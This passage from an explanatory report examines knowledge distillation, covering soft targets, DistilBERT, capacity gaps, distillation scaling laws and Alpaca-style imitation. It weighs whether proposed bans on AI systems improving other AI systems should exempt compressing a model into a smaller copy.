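# Distilling AI models into smaller copies: capability transfer or capability growth?

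## Distillation and the proposed exemption from bans on AI-trained AI

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to get a small model that does nearly as much as a large one but costs much less to run. Google, for instance, distilled its fast and cheap Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Distillation is routine and some years older than ChatGPT. It has become a policy question because some proposals for keeping AI under control would forbid AI systems from building or improving other AI systems, and distillation uses the outputs of one AI system to improve another. Read literally, such a ban would outlaw a large share of the cheap models people use. An exemption could let developers continue distilling, on the grounds that a copy contains nothing new. Whether that reasoning holds depends on what distillation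 does and what the bans are for.

### How models learn, and how one model can teach another

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text, while an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

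The computation needed to train or run a model is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six FLOP per parameter per token, so pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹³, or roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Running a finished model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore needs about 800 billion FLOP per token, while the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion, one-fiftieth as much. This saving is the commercial reason for distillation. Regulators like FLOP totals because they can count them before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

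Distilling a model requires access to it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it, modify it and read every probability it computes. A customer with paid access sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, while the company keeps the parameters and can filter requests or close the account. Either kind of access is enough for distillation, because a student can be trained on the model's outputs alone.

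Suppose a lab has a large model that answers customers' letters well but slowly. Engineers run half a million letters through it, save the answers, and fine-tune a small model on the pairs. The small model answers letters in much the same way, faster and for less money. This is compression distillation, the kind meant to produce a smaller or cheaper model with much of the teacher's ability. In this example, the engineers run the whole process, and no AI system makes decisions or does research.

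### Why some proposals forbid AI systems to improve AI systems

The plainest version of the ban comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans across a general range of tasks. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, and one of its conditions is "no AIs improving other AIs". David Wood's dw2 post *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024) lists the plan's first-phase measures, including a ban on AIs that can break out of their environment, a licensing system, and this condition, worded as a prohibition on developing and using AIs that improve other AIs "(at machine speed)".

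Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's director and the plan's lead author, explained the condition in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti said the other limits depend on it, because a cap on what AI systems may do does little if a system can improve itself past the cap, or if people can use it to improve another system past it. Miotti also worries that if AI systems improve one another at machine speed, humans, who already understand these systems poorly, will be unable to follow what is happening.

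The second point comes from the fear of a feedback loop in which AI does AI research and produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* models this loop and the diminishing returns that could slow it once researchers have made the easy discoveries. It estimates that the research effort needed to keep improving AI software has probably grown more slowly than the software has improved. If so, a fully automated loop could speed up. That prediction extrapolates from past rates, and nobody has yet observed such a loop. But the possibility explains why people who want to prevent superintelligence single out this activity.

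A ban on "AIs improving AIs" needs a definition of AI, or it would also cover compilers and spreadsheets. ControlAI uses the category of "found systems", meaning programs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written line by line by people. Miotti also describes them as grown. The ban covers found systems that improve other found systems. It does not cover people who improve AI by their own efforts, or handwritten code that optimises other handwritten code. Miotti says it also does not cover AI used for chip design or to transcribe a meeting of AI developers. The clear target, in Miotti's words, is "having GPT-4 considerably help with the development of GPT-5". Miotti sees a spectrum between the exempt uses and this target, and expects courts to settle the edge cases.

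Critics challenged the definition as soon as ControlAI announced the plan on an online forum. One commenter thought the condition should be dropped because it addressed few extra threats and would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that the category of found systems made the condition much less burdensome, since it affected only a very small subset of AI activities and spared most harmless software. The commenter then asked whether the category covered nearly every useful AI system of the day, including ChatGPT, given that gradient descent finds all their weights.

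Found systems may be a small fraction of all software, but they are nearly all of what people now call AI. The definition therefore protects ordinary programmers but does little for AI developers, who have to rely on the other half of the rule, which concerns "improving".

Neither the plan's published summary nor Miotti's explanation of the condition mentions distillation. Read plainly, the condition covers it, because teacher and student are both found systems and training improves the student. The teacher only answers queries, but Miotti's account extends to AIs that people *use* to improve AIs. However, Miotti's clear case is a weaker model helping to produce a stronger successor, whereas compression distillation uses a strong model to train a smaller, cheaper one. Someone who wrote the rule with GPT-5 in mind may not have considered small copies.

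Other proposals in the same spirit would treat it differently:

- **Human approval.** *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recalls a red line that an international group of scientists suggested in 2024: no AI system should be able to improve itself or others "without explicit human approval and assistance". Engineers who plan and run a distillation supply both, so on this wording they would hardly need an exemption. The same paper cautions that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.
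- **Automated research.** ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a later document, calls for a prohibition on precursors of superintelligence "such as automated AI research and hacking". The letter-answering example involves no automated research. A bill that ControlAI drafted for the United Kingdom likewise targets precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it in Parliament, though as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out, bills of this type very rarely become law.
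- **Computation.** Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay revised in 2025, argues against building human-level general AI. The technical appendix to Keep the Future Human proposes a way to count the computation behind a model's output, and the count includes whatever went into preparing the model's training data. By that method some of the teacher's FLOP would land on the student's bill, and a small copy would look a good deal larger on paper than it is.
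- **Pacing.** IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would have governments set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. Once developers crossed a threshold, incentives would shift their resources elsewhere, and one of the two approved destinations is the diffusion of AI capabilities, their spread to more users and uses. Making existing ability cheap is close to what this proposal wants more of.

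The exemption matters most under a rule worded like ControlAI's original condition, which depends on whether one AI improved another, regardless of how much or in which direction.

### Transfer, growth and efficiency

The case for the exemption relies on a distinction that people often blur when they talk about "better AI." The frontier is the most that any existing AI system can do at a given time. Distillation can have three separate effects.

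*Capability transfer* happens when a student gains an ability that another model already has. *Frontier growth* happens when a system gains an ability that no system had before. An *efficiency gain* happens when the same ability takes less computation, memory or money.

In a hypothetical example, the teacher scores 80 on a test, the best of any existing system, and costs $10 per thousand questions. The student scores 45 before distillation and 76 after, and costs $1 per thousand questions. Its 31-point gain is transfer rather than growth because the best score of any system is still 80. If the cheapest earlier way to score 76 cost $10 per thousand questions, there is also a tenfold efficiency gain. If the student had scored 83 instead, the three points above 80 would have been growth, regardless of what the engineers intended.

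Let *F* be the best existing score, *s* the student's score before training and *s′* its score afterwards. Transfer without growth means *s* < *s′* ≤ *F*, and growth means *s′* > *F*. Neither definition includes price, so an efficiency gain can come with transfer, growth or neither.

The symbols also omit the teacher's own score. A student that scores 83 on a test has beaten a teacher that scored 80, but it hasn't moved the frontier if another company's model scores 90. Looking at only one test can lead to the opposite error of missing a real advance. A student that learned from two teachers with different strengths might trail its teachers in each individual subject yet solve a problem that neither could.

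The argument for an exemption also depends on using "frontier" in its ordinary sense, the most that AI systems can do regardless of price. If the word meant the most that anyone can get out of an AI system for one dollar, every successful compression would advance the frontier.

### The argument for an exemption

With those terms fixed, the argument goes like this:

1. The purpose of a ban on AI systems improving AI systems is to prevent frontier growth.
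2. A student that learns to match its teacher gains only abilities that some existing model already has. This is capability transfer, usually with an efficiency gain, and it is not frontier growth.
3. Copying of this kind therefore lies outside the purpose of the ban.
4. Forbidding it anyway would deprive users of cheap models and prevent nothing that the ban exists to prevent.

The conclusion is that the ban should exempt compression distillation.

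The argument is reasonable. Lawmakers often exempt conduct that fits a rule's wording but not its purpose, and the feedback loop that Forethought models does seem to need each generation of AI to be better at research than the last, which a mere copy would not be. The third premise follows from the first two, so an opponent has to dispute one of those, dispute the fourth, or argue that the exemption would be unworkable even if the argument for it is sound.

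The first premise may describe the purpose too narrowly. Miotti wants the ban partly to keep other limits effective, and a limit set in FLOP is less effective against a student model that reaches the same ability with far fewer. Non-proliferation is also a goal of the same plan's second phase. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that every additional person or country with access to a dangerous technology adds to the risk, and that sufficiently powerful systems must not spread ungoverned. Someone who holds that view can accept that a copy does not advance the frontier and still object to the copy. Cheap copies may also contribute to capability growth indirectly, by making research on the next large model faster or less expensive.

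The weak word in the second premise is "match". Distillation trains the student to match the teacher, but its definition doesn't rule out the student surpassing the teacher. Experiments are needed to show whether students stay at or below the teacher's level in practice, and what happens when developers add reinforcement learning afterwards.

The fourth premise depends on users having no good substitute for distilled models. Developers can also make a small model by training it from scratch on human writing, or by storing a large model's parameters with less precision. Under a ban, users would lose only the advantage that distilled models have over these alternatives, and that advantage may be large or small depending on the task.

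The exemption would be difficult to enforce using training data alone. Harmless compression leaves one model's outputs in another model's training data, but using a current model to help build a stronger successor can do the same. Inspectors would therefore need a reliable test to distinguish the two, and to prevent capability growth, the test would have to work before the new model is finished.

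## Copying output probabilities: DistilBERT

Classical distillation trains the student on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. In a 2006 forerunner, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained a single small network on the scores that a large ensemble, a group of models that predict jointly, gave to unlabelled data. They called this model compression. The small networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean generalised the technique and named it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

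### Soft targets and temperature

Take a network that sorts photographs into cars, garbage trucks and carrots. For each photograph it computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

*qᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the logit of class *i*, *qᵢ* is its probability, and *T* is a number called the temperature. In normal use *T* is 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities without changing their order. With invented logits for a photograph of a car, the teacher's output looks like this:

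| Class | Logit | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 9 | 0.9932 | 0.718 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.0067 | 0.206 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.076 |

An ordinary training label would just be "car", which treats the other two classes as equally wrong. But at *T* = 1, the teacher's probabilities make the truck about 55 times as likely as the carrot, so the student can learn from a photograph with no truck in it that cars resemble trucks. A small orange car photographed from above might have the last two logits swapped, which would change its soft targets (the teacher's full set of probabilities) but not its label.

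At *T* = 1 this information hardly affects training, because the probabilities of truck and carrot are so small. Suppose the student gives car the right probability but splits the remainder equally between truck and carrot. The training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is then only about 0.004 above its minimum. At *T* = 4 the same student's loss is about 0.036 above its minimum, nine times as much, and gradient descent corrects the mistake more strongly.

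The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run a training example through the teacher and record its probabilities at a high temperature.
2. Run the same example through the student at the same temperature and measure how far its probabilities are from the teacher's.
3. If the correct answer is known, also measure the student's error against it at *T* = 1.
4. Add the two errors, with weights, and adjust the student's parameters to reduce the sum. The teacher's parameters stay fixed.

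Written out, the loss is

*L* = (1 − *w*) · *T*² · *H*(*p*, *q*) + *w* · *H*(*y*, *q*′)

where *p* and *q* are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature *T*, *y* is the true label, *q*′ is the student's output at *T* = 1, and *H*(*a*, *b*) = −Σ *aᵢ* log *bᵢ* is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch. The factor *T*² is there because a higher temperature shrinks the soft targets' effect on the parameters by roughly 1/*T*². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between teacher and labels. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small *w*. A small student cannot match the teacher exactly, and the true labels push its errors towards the right answer.

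The best temperature depends on the size of the student. Hinton and colleagues proved that at very high temperatures, distillation is equivalent to matching the teacher's logits, as Caruana's group had done. Strongly negative logits then count as much as the others, although the teacher's training barely constrains them and they may be mostly noise. A very small student does better if it ignores them. In the digit experiments below, students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

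### The digit 3 that the student never trained on

Hinton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. They trained it with strong regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its examples, and on images shifted by up to two pixels. The teacher made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with 800 units per layer, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20.

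Distillation thus cut the gap between the small network and the teacher from 79 errors to 7. The student's training images included no shifted digits, so any benefit it got from the teacher's training on them must have come through the teacher's probabilities.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors occurred because the bias for "3", a constant the network adds to that digit's logit, was too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and got 98.6% of the threes right. That result is slightly optimistic because they chose the correction that worked best on the test set. Even so, the student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits, though the student's training images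 alone would have given no reason to expect this.

The method also worked on a commercial problem, speech recognition. Averaging the predictions of ten copies of an acoustic model, each trained from a different random starting point, raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single student taught by this ensemble reached 60.8%, though it was only the size of one copy.

### DistilBERT

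BERT is a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018 and trained to fill in words hidden in a text. Other developers then fine-tune it for jobs such as sorting reviews or finding answers in a document. Sanh, Debut and colleagues at the company Hugging Face built a smaller version, which they described in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019).

Soft targets suit hidden-word prediction because several words are often reasonable. If the hidden word follows "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to words such as "future", "story" and "world". The original text would supply only one word as the target.

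The student has BERT's general design but six layers instead of twelve. Because the layers of both models have the same width, the researchers could copy the parameters of every second BERT layer into the student as its starting point. They then trained it on BERT's original corpus, English Wikipedia and a collection of books, using a sum of three losses. The distillation loss compares the student's probabilities with BERT's soft targets. The masked-language-modelling loss compares them with the word that was masked in the text. The cosine loss compares the two models' hidden states, the lists of numbers they compute before producing an output, and is lowest when the student's lists point in the same direction as BERT's.

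| | BERT-base | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 66 million |
| Time for one language test on an ordinary processor | 668 seconds | 410 seconds |
| GLUE, average of nine language tasks | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Film reviews sorted correctly (IMDb) | 93.46% | 92.82% |
| RTE, a GLUE task on whether one text follows from another | 69.3 | 59.9 |

DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's average GLUE score with 40% fewer parameters, but it scored more than nine points lower on one task, RTE. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that a similar score cannot show that a student kept abilities the benchmark leaves out. DistilBERT beat BERT on one GLUE task, WNLI, by 56.3 to 53.5. However, ELMo, an older and generally much weaker model, also scored 56.3, so the result is poor evidence that the student surpassed its teacher.

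Training took about 90 hours on eight V100 graphics processors, or 720 processor-hours. Sanh and colleagues compare this with RoBERTa, a model of the same family that took a day on 1,024 such processors, about 34 times as many processor-hours. But RoBERTa was a more ambitious project, and the 720 processor-hours don't include training BERT itself.

The researchers also tested the parts of the training method by removing them one at a time. Without the masked-language-modelling loss, the GLUE average fell by only 0.31 points. It fell by 1.46 without the cosine loss and by 2.96 without the distillation loss. The largest drop, 3.69 points, came from starting with random parameters instead of parameters copied from BERT's layers. So DistilBERT's performance depends a good deal on copying BERT's parameters directly, as well as on imitating its outputs.

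DistilBERT is a very clear case of capability transfer. It was trained on the same text as its teacher, BERT, and had nearly the same design, with no reinforcement learning or new data that might have supplied abilities BERT lacked. It performed worse than BERT overall, and BERT was already behind RoBERTa and other stronger models. DistilBERT's gain was in efficiency. In a test app on an iPhone 7 Plus, it answered questions 71% faster than the BERT version.

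### When a better teacher produces a worse student

In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) tested whether better teachers produce better students on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained the same kind of student, an 18-layer network called ResNet18, with larger and larger teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error if distillation stops early |
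|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24% | – |
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

Students of better teachers did slightly worse, and all three students did worse than the same network trained without a teacher. Distillation helped early in training and hurt towards the end, apparently because a small network could not fit both the teacher's targets and the labels. When the researchers dropped the teacher's targets partway through and finished training on the labels alone, every student beat the network trained without a teacher, though the weakest teacher still produced the best student.

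Researchers call this the capacity gap. On another image collection, Cho and Hariharan found that students' predictions matched their teachers' less often as the teachers grew, which suggests that a small network can't represent what a much larger one computes. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, describe three effects of enlarging the teacher. Its answers become more accurate, which helps the student, but its behaviour becomes harder to imitate and its growing confidence makes the soft targets less soft. The gain in accuracy outweighs the other two effects when the teacher is moderately larger, but not when it is very large.

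The evidence for the explanation from certainty is mixed. Cho and Hariharan raised the temperature to soften the targets again, but the gap remained. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* that larger teachers give the wrong answers more similar probabilities. In the earlier example, truck and carrot would look almost equally unlikely. A higher temperature pulls these probabilities closer together, which may be why it did not help. Li and colleagues got better students by increasing the differences between these probabilities instead.

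Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a different remedy, distilling the large teacher into a medium-sized "teacher assistant" and then the assistant into the student. Their student's accuracy on ImageNet was 65.20% without a teacher, 66.60% with direct distillation and 67.36% with an assistant. Cho and Hariharan had tried much the same method and found no benefit. The two groups used different networks and settings, and the disputed gains are below one percentage point, so the assistant helps modestly at best.

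### Distillation scaling laws

These experiments used small image classifiers. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, did the corresponding work for language models, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They looked for a formula that predicts a student's loss before anyone trains it. Loss here means cross-entropy on real text, and lower is better. With their symbols slightly simplified, the formula is

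*L*(student) = *L*(teacher) + *M* × (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ

*M* = *L*(teacher)^(−*c*₀) × [1 + (*L*(teacher) / (*d*₁ × *L*(alone)))^(1/*f*₁)]^(−*c*₁*f*₁)

The formula takes the student's number of parameters *N*, the number of tokens *D* in the distillation data, and the teacher's loss. *L*(alone) is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on *D* tokens, and a separate formula computes it from *N* and *D*. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. The predictions came within about 1% of the measured losses.

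The expression in parentheses shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains for longer, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. *M* represents how hard this particular teacher is to imitate. A better teacher lowers the first term, *L*(teacher), but raises *M*, and past a certain point the increase in *M* outweighs the gain. This is the capacity gap again. In the formula, it depends on the teacher's and student's relative ability to learn, not just their size, so a small teacher with very long training can also be too good for its student.

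Because the constants are all positive, the formula always gives the student a higher loss than the teacher. In some experimental runs, however, the student finished with a lower loss, so the teacher's performance is not a strict limit even in the simplest form of distillation.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has uses beyond training this one student. Training directly is therefore more efficient for a developer who wants a single small model and has no teacher.

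Running the teacher also takes compute. If an 8-billion-parameter student trains on a trillion tokens, its own training takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rules of thumb. Computing soft targets for those tokens with a 400-billion-parameter teacher takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 17 times as much. The developer can save the targets and reuse them to train several students, which spreads the teacher's compute across them.

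With enough data and computation, ordinary training always caught up with distillation. This weakens the claim that a ban on distillation would deprive people of cheap models, although developers would need more data and computation to make equally good ones without a teacher. But the finding is about cross-entropy and may not carry over to skills such as solving math problems.

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, explain why distillation would be faster but reach the same result as ordinary training. They proved for two simple kinds of model that training on the teacher's outputs and training on real labels converge to the same solution, but real labels are noisier. If "day" is right 60% of the time and "life" 40%, a student learning from raw text sees only one of the words each time and its parameters swing back and forth, whereas a good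 teacher gives it both probabilities every time. The advantage of distillation grows with this randomness and vanishes when each question has a single certain answer. The proofs don't cover large neural networks, but the group's experiments with GPT-2, an early language model, agreed with them.

### Weak teachers

In Busbridge and colleagues' formula, a teacher's only relevant property is its loss. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found that this holds on text like the training data but not on other text. They trained 24 teachers that varied in size and amount of training text, and paired each with the same 1.7-billion-parameter student. Among the teachers with the most training, the largest improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 2.8% over ordinary training, while one no bigger than the student improved it by 4.3%.

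Weaker teachers could help too. A teacher with under half the student's parameters and three-fifths of its training data raised benchmark accuracy by a relative 1.3%, provided that the true next tokens kept most of the weight in the loss. The gain was only about half a percentage point, and Lu and Liu picked the best of six weightings for each kind of test, so it could be partly luck. The same teacher made the student slightly worse at predicting text. A teacher identical to the student except for its random seed gave a more convincing result, improving all three of their measures.

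*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from weak teachers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher scores it token by token. The teachers had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, and whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student's best score exceeded the teacher's. The capacity gap also reappeared, with a half-billion-parameter student peaking at 40.8% under a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7% under a 14-billion-parameter one.

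These students outperformed their teachers but did not exceed what models of their size could already do. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with a teacher of its own size. The higher score is within half a point of what direct reinforcement learning achieved. Using the small teacher produced part of that ability with less compute.

Still, weak-to-strong distillation complicates an exemption for copying. Lu and Liu point out that the best available teacher for a new frontier model often comes from the previous generation. Miotti wants to forbid using one model to help train a stronger successor, but an exemption for "distillation" that did not mention the relative strength of teacher and student would also permit this.

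The classical method also has practical limits. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models that fill in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Beyond a certain amount, more teacher-generated data made the students worse, because matching the teacher on the teacher's passages did not prepare them for the half-finished passages they produced themselves.

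Matching soft targets requires the teacher's output probabilities, and DistilBERT's method also requires the teacher's parameters. A customer who receives only text from the teacher can train a student only on those answers.

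## Training on written answers: Alpaca

To distil a teacher from its text alone, a developer sends it prompts, saves the answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict each answer token by token. The loss for one answer is

*L* = −Σₜ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is token number *t* of the teacher's answer, and *q* is the probability that the student gives to that token after the prompt and the answer so far. The prompt's own tokens usually don't count towards the loss.

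### The information that text leaves out

This is the cross-entropy of classical distillation with a cruder target, which gives 1 to the token the teacher wrote and 0 to all others. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) calls this hard distillation, in contrast to soft distillation from the teacher's probabilities. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hard distillation is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The training code is the same whether a person or a model wrote the answers.

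With enough answers, the student can still learn the teacher's probabilities, because each word appears in proportion to its probability. But rare alternatives take many answers to appear. In the earlier photograph example, a developer who could collect only the teacher's answers would see "garbage truck" about once in 150 answers.

In practice, a student trained on written answers may not lose much compared with one trained on the teacher's probabilities. In *ReAD*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one, using 20 million tokens for each ability. On steerability, roughly how well a model follows instructions, the student started at 49.2 out of 100 and reached 52.8 with written answers and 54.2 with the teacher's probabilities. The teacher scored 90.0.

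### How Stanford made Alpaca

The best-known early case is Alpaca, which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University described in *Alpaca* (2023). OpenAI and other companies already had models that followed written requests well, but academics had nothing comparable that they could take apart. They did have LLaMA, a family of pretrained models that Meta had just released to researchers. LLaMA could continue a text, but it often failed to do what the text asked. The Stanford group taught the 7-billion-parameter version to follow instructions, with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the teacher:

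1. They took 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct.
2. They showed pairs from this set to text-davinci-003 as examples and had it write more instructions.
3. Text-davinci-003 also wrote the answers. The group ended up with 52,000 different instructions and paid OpenAI less than $500.
4. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the result for three hours on eight A100 processors, which cost less than $100.

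So people wrote only the 175 starting examples. Developers still use this method. For *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian language models, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B generated both the user requests and the replies.

Five of the Stanford authors, all students, then compared Alpaca's answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. The prompts were everyday requests, such as writing an email. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the group, who warned that their test was limited in scale and variety. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%.

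The group also reported that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For instance, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though Dodoma replaced it in 1974. The group restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using its outputs to build competing models.

A wider test gave less favorable results. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the larger LLaMA 13B on the Alpaca data and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. They also tried a training set the same size as Alpaca's, with answers from GPT-4.

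| | LLaMA 13B before fine-tuning | With Alpaca data | With GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against text-davinci-003 | – | 21.9% | 63.1% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 42.3 | 45.0 | 46.9 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM) | 14.5 | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| Programming | 28.6 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| Questions in many languages (TyDiQA) | 43.2 | 31.1 | 23.5 |

Training on GPT-4's answers almost tripled the student's win rate, but the student's maths score ended only two points above LLaMA's original score, and its score on the multilingual test fell by nearly half. GPT-4's answers were two and a half times as long as Alpaca's. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, tended to favour models whose answers contained many different tokens, so the win rate partly measures length. The programming score rose by eight points, which is harder to attribute to style.

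### Style without ability

By the spring of 2023, many people in the industry believed that cheap imitation would soon eliminate the advantage of closed models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned students of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of data. Most of the data came from conversations that users had posted online, so the researchers did not have to query ChatGPT for it.

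About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On benchmarks of factual questions, exam questions and programming, however, the students did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more imitation data did not improve the results, but starting from a larger model did.

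Gudibande and colleagues explained the mismatch by measuring style. On prompts that ChatGPT had answered with a list, LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% of the time after fine-tuning on 150 million tokens. ChatGPT did so 83% of the time when asked again. The share of LLaMA's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a student model compared two machine-learning algorithms in ChatGPT's usual format, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have had trouble noticing. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends when the researchers tried it as a judge.

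Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained separate student models on them.

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

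ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. Some of that gain probably also came from learning the answer format. The test accepts only answers that match the expected wording, which favours brief answers, and 6,000 short answers cannot contain many of the facts needed for the test. The same rule may have marked correct answers from the wordier students as wrong. Even so, the broad students did not improve at programming or exam questions, which supports the main finding.

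Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, and that a little fine-tuning mainly trains it to use what it already has. They also warned that if the teacher's answers contain facts the student never learned, the student learns to answer confidently whether or not it has the relevant facts. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites later studies in which fine-tuning a model on new knowledge made it hallucinate more.

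### Where Alpaca's ability came from

LLaMA 7B had been pretrained on a trillion tokens before the Stanford group began fine-tuning it. The 52,000 answers in the Alpaca data average 65 tokens each, for a total of about 3.4 million, or roughly one token for every 300,000 in pretraining. Most of Alpaca's knowledge of geography, grammar or programming must therefore have come from LLaMA.

Alpaca was therefore LLaMA with a new way of responding, rather than a compressed copy of text-davinci-003. DistilBERT was a compressed copy of BERT, since it took layers from BERT and trained on the same corpus. Alpaca also wasn't an example of frontier growth, because its teacher could already follow instructions and answered more accurately. Alpaca learned one modest ability from its teacher, which was to treat a text as a request and answer in a suitable form.

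A ban on distillation, which some claim would deprive people of cheap models, would mainly have made models like Alpaca more expensive. Alpaca's developers could have used human writing instead, but somebody would have had to recruit the writers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on Open Assistant, a set of about 35,000 examples that people had written from scratch. The resulting model won 58.1% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, far more than the same model fine-tuned on the Alpaca data. Its answers were also longer, which will have helped because the judge was GPT-4, which tends to favor longer answers.

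The result also adds to the problem of weak teachers with strong students. If a few million tokens can bring out capabilities a pretrained model already has, a lab could use an older model's answers to turn a new, more capable model into a working assistant, and the training records would look much like Alpaca's.

### Small, large and targeted sets of answers

Later research mostly supports the view that small sets of answers transfer format. Its usual name is the superficial alignment hypothesis, after a 2023 experiment in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a way to measure it. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a score δ as the length in bits of the shortest program that achieves the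 score:

*C*(*T*_δ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ δ }

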